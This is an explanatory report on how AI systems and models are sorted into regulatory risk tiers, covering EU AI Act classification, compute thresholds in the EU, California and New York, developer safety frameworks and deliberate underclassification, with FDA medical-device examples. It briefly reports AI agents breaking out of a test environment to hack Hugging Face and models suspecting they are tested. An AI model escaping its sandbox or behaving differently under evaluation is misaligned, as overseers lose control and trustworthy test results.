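The first 11 participants used the tool under observation, each on a real project. One project analysed live video from trains to spot fights. Ten of the 11 later answered a questionnaire, and half of those agreed that they felt confident classifying a system on their own with the tool. The other 67 participants worked unobserved; 21 reported trouble with particular questions, and nine singled out the question about EU product laws and third-party assessment.

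The observed sessions help explain these difficulties. To answer the product question, participants had to know which of 20 laws might cover their system and when each law requires an outside assessment. Some were unsure whether their project counted as AI. The term "safety component" caused particular trouble because the Machinery Regulation defines it differently, so an engineer who knows that law can misapply the AI Act without noticing. Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines have since confirmed that only the AI Act's definition matters.

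Participants also misread the question about banned practices. Several considered how their system might be misused, although the question asked about its intended use, and often chose the wrong category as a result. Participants whose systems had a clear purpose were more confident than those whose systems were broad or unfinished.

These figures measure difficulty rather than accuracy. The researchers did not report how many of the 78 final classifications were correct, and someone who finds the questions easy can still answer them wrongly. It is also unclear whether other providers would find classification easier or harder. Most will not have this tool, but many participants worked in engineering or data science, and people at an industrial company probably know more about product law than the founders of a small software firm.

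The 67 unobserved participants rated access to an expert very highly, but only six of them clicked to see the contact details, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on a helpline. People may ask for help only when they know they are confused, in which case an engineer who unknowingly has the wrong definition in mind would not ask.

Earlier work by Hanif and colleagues comes closest to a study of accuracy. They tested a decision tree for classifying AI systems and found that people without legal training classified example cases more accurately and more quickly with it than without it. But they used a draft of the Act, so their results cannot give an error rate for the current rules.

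In a proper measurement, providers and an independent panel would classify the same systems without seeing each other's answers. To estimate an underclassification rate of around 15% to within five percentage points, the panel would have to find about 196 high-risk systems. That means examining about 780 systems if a quarter are high-risk, and about 2,800 if 7% are. A regulator could reduce the work by sampling mainly from areas such as hiring, where high-risk systems are common, but the result would then apply only to those areas.

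### How often chemical classifiers disagree

Chemical regulators have applied the GHS for much longer, and their record suggests that practice does not remove disagreement. Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar (2020) compared official lists of classified chemicals from the European Union, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand. The lists matched for 54% of cancer classifications, 66% of those for inherited genetic damage and only 37% of those for harm to reproduction. Governments drew up these lists, so sellers wanting milder labels is not an obvious explanation for the differences.

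If each chemical had one correct category, every disagreement would mean that at least one list was wrong. With four lists, the average error rate per list would be at least a quarter of the disagreement rate, or about 12% for cancer and 16% for harm to reproduction. The real rate could be higher, because all four lists can agree on a wrong category, or lower, because some differences are not errors. Countries may adopt different parts of the GHS, and their experts may have relied on different studies.

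Inspections show companies' mistakes more directly. In a 2018 project coordinated through the European Chemicals Agency, national inspectors checked about 3,400 mixtures, such as detergents, on the EU market. About 44% broke at least one rule, and about 17% had the wrong classification. Many of the other faults were in labels and safety data sheets, so a company can evidently classify a product correctly and still fail to meet the duties that follow. Because inspectors in such projects rarely choose products at random, these rates may not hold for the whole market.

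The 17% figure for chemical mixtures is a reason to expect a substantial error rate in AI, but it is not a reliable estimate or minimum. AI systems may be harder to classify, since there is often a formula for classifying mixtures and none for AI systems. But a mixture also offers more chances for error. If a company had to judge ten hazard classes and got 2% of those judgments wrong, about 18% of its products would contain at least one error. Most providers under the AI Act face a single main decision, whether a system is high-risk.

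### Vague rules, missing facts and missing expertise

A regulator cannot tell from an error rate alone what to fix. Some mistakes happen because the rule is vague, others because the person classifying the system lacks a fact about it or does not know the law. One way to separate these causes is to give two experts the same file. If they disagree with each other, the rule is probably vague. If they agree but the provider reached a different answer, the provider probably lacked expertise. If neither can answer without asking how the system works, the file is missing a fact.

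Many of the unsettled cases among the German startups seem to belong in the last group. The appliedAI Institute could not classify one company's motion-capture system because it could not tell from the description whether the system could identify individuals. A news-scanning agent was unclear because it might generate synthetic content, which would trigger transparency duties. The companies could presumably have answered both questions immediately. The same is true of shift-planning software, which the institute thinks might be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers but could easily become high-risk if it uses workers' personal characteristics.

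Answering the product-law question mostly takes expertise. For many products, the answer is already somewhere in the 20 laws, but a software developer is unlikely to know where. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend giving users a short summary of each law, examples of the products it covers and the conditions for an outside assessment. A regulator could go further and publish a searchable list of product types. The list would be tedious to compile, but one agency would do the work once instead of thousands of companies doing it separately.

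Legislators and courts have to settle what "materially influencing" a decision means and how limited a "limited capacity" is, because more information about the system will not resolve either question. In the meantime, the Commission's examples can reduce the uncertainty. Court rulings on the high-risk rules may take years, because the duties for listed uses start only in December 2027 and someone then has to bring a case.

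Some cases involve more than one problem. The institute also failed to classify a platform that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries, partly because it did not know where customers would use the platform. Even with that information, someone would have to decide whether a warning about battery wear performs a safety function or only helps the owner plan maintenance. The amended definition makes this easier to decide, but the provider still has to establish whether a missed warning could lead to a fire.

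Missing facts are probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people classified systems with more confidence when they had first set out the system's purpose, functions and context of use. They recommend asking for the system's inputs, outputs, intended purpose, users and human oversight before asking the legal questions. A rule could require every provider that classifies its own system to give this description and the one fact that would change the result. For the CV tool, that fact would be that it scores applicants, which an inspector could check by running a few CVs through it.

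## Assigning tiers to general-purpose models by compute and capability

The CV tool's tier depends on one fact about its use. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can't be sorted this way because the same model can rank job applicants, write poems and explain how a virus spreads. Lawmakers have therefore sorted these models by properties of the models themselves, mainly the amount of computation used to train them. Developers also sort their models by what they can do in tests.

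### Training compute as a stand-in for risk

Nobody can measure a general-purpose model's risk directly before release, because that would mean assessing every use, including those customers find later. An easier measure that tends to rise with the risk can stand in for it. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, was an obvious candidate because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

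The usual estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it would take 1.2 × 10^25.

Using compute to estimate risk assumes that more compute means more capability and that more capability means more potential harm. The first assumption has weakened as developers have learned to get more capability from the same compute. The second ignores how people use the model and what safeguards surround it.

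### The EU presumption and how to rebut it

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission when the model passes the threshold, or when it becomes known that the model will, and within two weeks at the latest.
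2. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model does not belong in the tier.
3. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

The extra duties are to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

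The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but presents no systemic risk, according to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Because the duties apply while the Commission decides, a provider gains little by prolonging the argument. As with new medical devices, the default is strict but the provider can contest it. The default for AI models is less burdensome, however, because the model can stay on sale during the review.

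Under Article 51(1), as quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools. Compute is only evidence of those capabilities, so the presumption can be wrong in either direction. Providers can rebut it for weak models above the threshold. The Commission can designate a strong model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

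Besides test results, the Act's criteria for designation include the model's size, the quality of its training data and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and with new reasons.

The Commission may have difficulty knowing when to use this power. A provider whose model is below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission or its panel has to notice the model and gather enough evidence to designate it. Designation is likely to work better for well-known models than for capable ones that a company uses mainly inside its own products.

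### The higher threshold in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

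Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the National Law Review reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't set a standard for the framework, but developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

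New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the other two.

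California defines the tier by compute rather than treating compute as evidence that a model belongs in it. A developer therefore cannot rebut the classification, and no agency can designate a model below the threshold. This makes the law simpler to apply, but leaves it no way to deal with a dangerous model that used less compute. Such a model is not underclassified, because the law's criteria put it outside the tier. In the EU, by contrast, a model with high-impact capabilities that used less than 10^25 operations is underclassified until someone corrects the classification.

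In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

Even when a model is in the regulated tier, a particular duty may not apply to it. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That threshold concerns the kind of harm done, so a lower compute threshold would not have made the incident reportable.

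### Which threshold a frontier Claude model crosses

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

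*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure includes the later stages of training, citing a clarification on social media. California also counts those stages. The post quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26.

| Training operations | EU (above 10^25) | California and New York (above 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
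| 9 × 10^24 | Outside, unless the Commission designates it | Outside |
| 2 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Outside |
| 5 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Outside |
| 3 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model |

A Claude model of the kind Kaplan describes would most likely fall in one of the two middle rows, above the EU threshold and below the American one. Kaplan gives an upper limit rather than a figure for each model, so a small model could be below both thresholds. A frontier model, however, would avoid the EU presumption only if it used less than a tenth of California's figure.

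This does not put Anthropic outside SB 53. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to the LessWrong post that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but it has to publish transparency reports only for the models above the threshold. The company publishes long safety reports on its smaller models anyway. A competitor that reached the same capability without ever training a model above 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law.

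### How efficiency gains erode a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put g at about six. Estimates from a year or two earlier were closer to three. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the two figures give:

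| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |

With sixfold gains, developers could within about 15 months match a model at California's threshold while staying below the EU's. This matters because a model's ability to help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous after a better model comes out. If only the newest capabilities were dangerous, it would not matter, because developers at the frontier would still be using large amounts of compute.

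Nesov's guesses about Anthropic's models illustrate the point. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with about 10^26 operations. The California law covers only models that used more than that. As an outsider, Nesov was guessing at both figures, and revised earlier guesses in the reply in light of Anthropic's announcement.

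Developers can also get capability cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. A rule can cover distilled models explicitly, as New York's bill did when the legislature passed it in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes. That version included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

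### Compute spent at run time

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, which often improves the answer. The extra computation happens each time someone uses the model, so it does not count toward the training total. As a rough rule, generating one token takes two operations per parameter. For the model with 100 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and an answer that follows 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training total is 9 × 10^24 either way, just below the EU threshold.

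The research group Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing is weak evidence of cause, and the two explanations would affect a compute threshold differently. California's compute total includes reinforcement learning, so gains from it at least come with more counted compute, whereas gains from longer reasoning do not.

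Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rules based on training compute would become much less effective if developers put more of their compute into running models. A regulator could count run-time compute too, but the amount depends on the customer. One person may let a model work for a minute and another may run a thousand copies for a week, so the same model would be in different tiers for different users.

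### Fixed thresholds can also capture too much

The opposite worry is that a fixed compute threshold will capture too many models as chips get cheaper and training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. These forecasts relied on public estimates of training compute. If such estimates typically run high, as they did for Anthropic, the true numbers will be lower.

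*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, calls the EU's 10^25 threshold "too blunt" and asks for a higher one. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption for most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of them among the most capable in the world, though the Commission could still designate them one by one. For harmless models above the threshold, letting providers rebut the presumption seems better than raising the threshold, provided the Commission decides quickly.

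Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest run to determine its own tier, and companies rarely publish that figure. A moving threshold would also end developers' obligations for older models as the largest run grew, even though those models' capabilities had not changed.

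### Why regulators still use compute

The best reply to these objections is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training ends, and usually before it begins. The developer can therefore prepare tests and security in advance, and the regulator can ask about the model before anyone uses it. Capabilities, by contrast, become clear only after much of the training, and some only after release.

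California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and issue its first report by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the review must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result.

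Compute does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third. An outsider can estimate it from the hardware:

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40% of that peak. The total is about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who guessed 55% would get 1.1 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above California's threshold. Guesses about the number of chips or the length of training can be much further off. Verification depends mainly on access to the developer's records, which would let an inspector calculate the total with little trouble.

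Even when a compute count is precise, people can dispute what belongs in it. The German lobbying submission argues that developers cannot isolate the compute used to generate the synthetic data that ends up in a model's training set. A developer could also deliberately keep its training compute just below a threshold.

Developers have recently discussed pretraining loss as another measure. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It would capture most of the efficiency gains that a compute total misses, because a model that learns more from the same compute has a lower loss. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each developer adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared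 measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. For instance, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ greatly in what they can do for a user.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, favours compute over other measures of cost but recommends combining it with other metrics. That seems right. A compute threshold works reasonably well as a first filter if it only requires developers to notify the regulator and run tests, but it works badly as the only way to identify dangerous models. Since notification takes little effort, a regulator can set the threshold low and make the more burdensome duties depend on the test results.

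### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Several developers also set capability thresholds for themselves. Their safety frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. California's law now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework, and it uses a compute threshold to determine which developers must do so.

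Testing for a dangerous capability is harder than counting operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes one of the more direct methods. Researchers ask novices, some with access to the model and some without, to carry out a simulated version of the main steps in making a biological weapon. The difference in success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

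The result can fall clearly below the threshold, clearly above it or in between. In unclear cases, developers have often applied the stronger safeguards unless they could rule the capability out. This reverses the burden of proof, as the FDA's treatment of missing data does.

Anthropic made the best-known decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard. The standard required Anthropic to protect the model better against theft and to add filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models passed the threshold for this standard. It could not do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model passed it. In a small trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus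 4 scored 63%. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the lower standard.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. Its Preparedness Framework has a "High" level, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" level, for those that could create new ones. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

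These decisions were relatively easy because both companies could still sell their models, although the safeguards cost money and sometimes blocked legitimate work by biologists or security researchers. Precaution is less attractive when the higher tier would delay or prevent a release, so a developer's caution at the lower threshold is weak evidence of what it would do at the next one.

The third version of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, sets a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. By September, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning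 of a sudden jump in capability.

### Weaknesses of developers' self-assessment

The developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and then sells the model. It can also change the rules, as Anthropic did when the February 2026 version of its policy dropped an earlier promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but a tier that the developer can redefine is less reliable than one set by law.

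California's SB 53 accepts some of this risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how the state is implementing the law, explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify their claims. Those bodies can do so only if the companies disclose enough about their tests for someone else to judge them.

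The tests may miss abilities because testers have limited time, and users may later find better prompts or connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. Small trials also leave the success rate uncertain. If none of 30 novices succeeds with a model's help, the true success rate could be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate of 1%, a developer would need about 300 novices, all of whom failed. Even a 1% success rate could be unacceptable for a weapon that might kill thousands of people.

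Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, cost less than trials with people, but the best models now get nearly everything right on many of them. A low score on an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a nearly perfect score sets no upper limit on what it can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that developers justify releases partly by such upper limits. It suggests measuring models on unsolved problems, though a regulator would then have to wait to see which ones the model solved.

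Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which tests models for several leading developers, also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had already warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that governments and companies expected them to play. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests a less reliable guide.

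A rule that places models in the higher tier unless tests rule it out will place more models there as tests get less conclusive. This is the safer error, but a "High" rating is less informative if nearly every new model has it. Developers would then need better evidence for the next threshold up, where tests are even harder to design.

Outside testing would reduce the conflict of interest. In November 2026, advisers to California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. These recommendations are not yet law. Independent testers would face the same saturated benchmarks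 and small trials as the developers, but they would not lose sales by reporting that a result was unclear.

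## Deliberate underclassification

Developers that test their own models and companies that classify their own products have a reason to interpret unclear results in their own favour. Some may go further and design the product or word its description to fit a lower tier. The temptation is strongest where duties increase sharply at a tier boundary and the tier depends on a description the company writes itself, particularly if few people check it.

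### What a company gains from a lower tier

The gap between tiers can be large, as American wellness products show. In *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, the FDA says it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are medical devices. Their makers can therefore skip registration, 510(k) notification, manufacturing quality rules and injury reporting. Without injury reports, the FDA loses evidence that could show a product was in the wrong tier. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026), a law firm's note, says that going straight to market can significantly change a company's costs and launch date.

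The gap is smaller between products that both need FDA review, but makers still benefit from taking the lighter route. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024. The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request, and only nine devices went through De Novo. De Novo devices are more novel, so some of the difference reflects harder questions, but the researchers think the quicker review and lighter evidence requirements probably drew makers towards the 510(k).

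Under the EU AI Act, a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption frees itself and its customers from their respective high-risk duties, which presumably makes the product easier to sell. The provider still has to document its reasoning and register the system, which leaves a public record. A provider gains more by wording the intended purpose so that it matches no listed use, because it then avoids even those two duties and leaves no public record.

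### Wording the purpose

In 2016 the US Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. One is software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA's wellness policy extends similar treatment to low-risk hardware, and to some products that do mention a disease. Much then depends on what the maker claims, as these examples from the guidance show:

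| Wellness claim | Medical claim |
|---|---|
| Tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Helps treat an anxiety disorder |
| Helps people keep a healthy weight | Treats or diagnoses obesity |
| Improves concentration and problem-solving | Diagnoses or treats autism |

In the first two rows, the same app could carry either claim. Classifying by claim makes some sense, because a person who buys an app as a sleep tracker is less likely to rely on it instead of seeing a doctor. But a maker can build the product first and choose the claim afterwards.

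Under the policy, a product that pierces the skin is never low-risk, however it is described. The FDA gives the example of a glucose sensor with tiny needles, sold for learning about nutrition and labelled as unsuitable for people with diabetes. The claim counts as a wellness claim, but the policy does not cover the sensor because its needles pierce the skin.

Congress also excluded some software that advises doctors, known as clinical decision support. The software qualifies only if it lets the doctor review the basis for each recommendation and its maker does not intend the doctor to rely mainly on the recommendations. The test depends on the maker's intention, so software can qualify even if a doctor with four minutes per patient accepts every recommendation without reviewing its basis.

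The FDA relaxed this policy too in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the agency does not define. The software's maker will usually be the first to judge whether more than one option is appropriate, and a maker that wants to avoid device rules has a reason to conclude that only one is.

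*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued its wellness and decision support guidance without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the two documents as a way to promote innovation in AI, though neither specifically mentions AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that developers still cannot always tell whether AI analysis of wearable data falls under the wellness policy, and that similar questions remain about generative AI.

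Even a maker that accepts that its product is a medical device can describe it differently to the regulator and to customers. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised as having capabilities beyond their cleared uses. Some of this may be careless marketing, but the result for patients is the same whether or not it is deliberate.

### Whoop's blood pressure estimates

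Whoop sells a fitness-tracking wristband. In 2025 it offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates a user's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The user calibrates it once with an ordinary cuff. Whoop called this a wellness feature and sold it without FDA clearance.

The FDA disagreed, arguing in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, which SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reprints, that measuring blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says. Under the agency's regulations, a product's intended use depends on the maker's objective intent, which the agency can infer from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. Whoop's website had promised "medical-grade" insights, and the app showed each reading on a coloured gauge with a target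 range. The FDA found that Whoop's disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence, and pointed to people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The agency also disputed that the feature was low-risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure, who might then put off treatment and suffer a stroke.

Whoop kept selling the feature and argued its case. Some lawyers sympathised. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called the letter aggressive and noted that it came less than a month after the US health secretary had urged all Americans to use wearables, including Whoop's.

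Six months later the FDA changed its policy. Under the 2026 guidance, a non-invasive product may show blood pressure for wellness purposes if it meets six conditions. Among other things, it must not guide medical treatment or claim to replace an authorised device, and any figures that resemble clinical ones need validation. One of the FDA's examples closely resembles Whoop's product: a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help users judge their activity and recovery. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the policy as a departure from the agency's 2025 position, though an official said in an FDA webinar that its basic tenets "remain unchanged". In June 2026 Whoop's chief executive announced that the FDA had closed the case. The agency's letter cites the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling,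 and covers only the modified version.

Under the new conditions, a claim to be "medical grade" or a reference to a diagnostic threshold disqualifies a product. But makers also gain more from the right wording than they did before the change. A maker can validate a wellness reading with its own tests or with published studies, but needs FDA authorisation to sell the same sensor for detecting hypertension. Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance* describes a separate draft from 23 January 2026 on the clinical evidence such devices need. In 2025 the FDA was worried that a false reading could delay treatment. That risk depends on how accurate the sensor is and how people use it, and a more modest label may not change either much.

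### Disclaimers under the AI Act

The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about disclaimers. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including instructions and advertisements. If those materials present the system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales pitch promote them.

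A general writing assistant whose terms forbid its use in recruitment is still high-risk if the provider's website shows a manager asking it to pick the best five of 80 applicants. If the provider removes that example and clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials, the system is probably not high-risk.

In the draft, the European Commission also rejects a popular argument for a low tier, that a human makes the final decision. It explains that a provider cannot lower a system's tier simply by requiring human involvement. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight were enough to lower the tier, no compliant system would be classified as high-risk.

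### Small differences that add up

A maker can also obtain a lower tier by choosing a favorable predecessor to compare its product with. In a 510(k), that predecessor, called the predicate, may itself have reached the market by resembling an older device. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) examines how slight differences can accumulate over many such comparisons, until the newest device bears little resemblance to the one that was tested.

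Under a hypothetical standard, reviewers accept a diagnostic program as equivalent to its predicate if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points lower. If the original program detected 90% of cases, a descendant seven generations later could detect as few as 76%, even though every comparison met the standard.

*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Surgeons implant these meshes to support weak tissue, for example in a hernia repair. The typical mesh had 33 ancestors spread over about seven generations. About 97% of the 400 older devices in the network descended from six meshes on sale before 1976, when makers did not have to prove safety or effectiveness.

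Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes that had since been recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Those three stayed on sale for three to five years before the recall, long enough for other makers to cite them. Zargar and Carr could not show that the descendants shared the flaws, since a new mesh may copy one feature of its predicate and not another. But they found no clinical data in the FDA's public files for the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each.

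Makers can also combine predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg describe the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined features of three earlier devices. Each feature had a precedent, so the implant reached patients without a clinical test of the combination. The maker later recalled it because it shed particles.

Tracing such chains by hand is slow, so Lefkovich and Rothenberg tried a faster method that a regulator could automate. The FDA gives each kind of device a product code. Equivalent devices should have the same intended use, so a change of code along the chain is a reason for reviewers to look more closely, though it does not show that a device is unsafe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg applied the method to the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices under 15 codes, including codes for freezing probes and operating tables.

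Chains of AI devices appear to be growing faster. The meshes' predicates were 4.5 years old on average, while the median predicate in Almarie and colleagues' study was 2.2 years old. At that pace, seven generations take about 15 years. More than a third of the predicates did not use machine learning. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of products for intensive care, found mostly small differences between AI devices and their predicates, but three products had predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

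All of this can happen without dishonesty, because a maker may believe that its device resembles the predicate, and each reviewer sees only one small step. The FDA's draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, favours predicates without a design-related recall, but an FDA list of planned guidance still has the final version "under construction". The advice would also miss many of the mesh cases, because the recalled ancestor was on average three generations back. It would work better to compare each new device with the last one that went through a proper trial, as well as with its immediate predicate. In the diagnostic example, that would limit the total loss to two points instead of 14.

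### Splitting a system into parts

A provider might divide a high-risk system into modules that each look minor. Under the Commission's draft, the parts are judged together if they jointly and materially influence a decision about an individual. A part can keep its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed outputs that influence the decision.

A welfare office might use one program to return incomplete forms, another to estimate each applicant's risk of fraud and a third to order the queue using that estimate. The form checker could qualify for the exemption if it works independently of the others. The queue program could not qualify because the fraud estimate determines who waits, even though sorting a queue sounds clerical.

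Nobody has yet tested this rule on a real attempt at evasion. Banking has a longer record of people evading a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers avoid a report by making several smaller ones. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, took $100,000 in cash to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. Congress had made such splitting a crime in 1986. Banks must also add together the cash transactions they know one person has made in a day.

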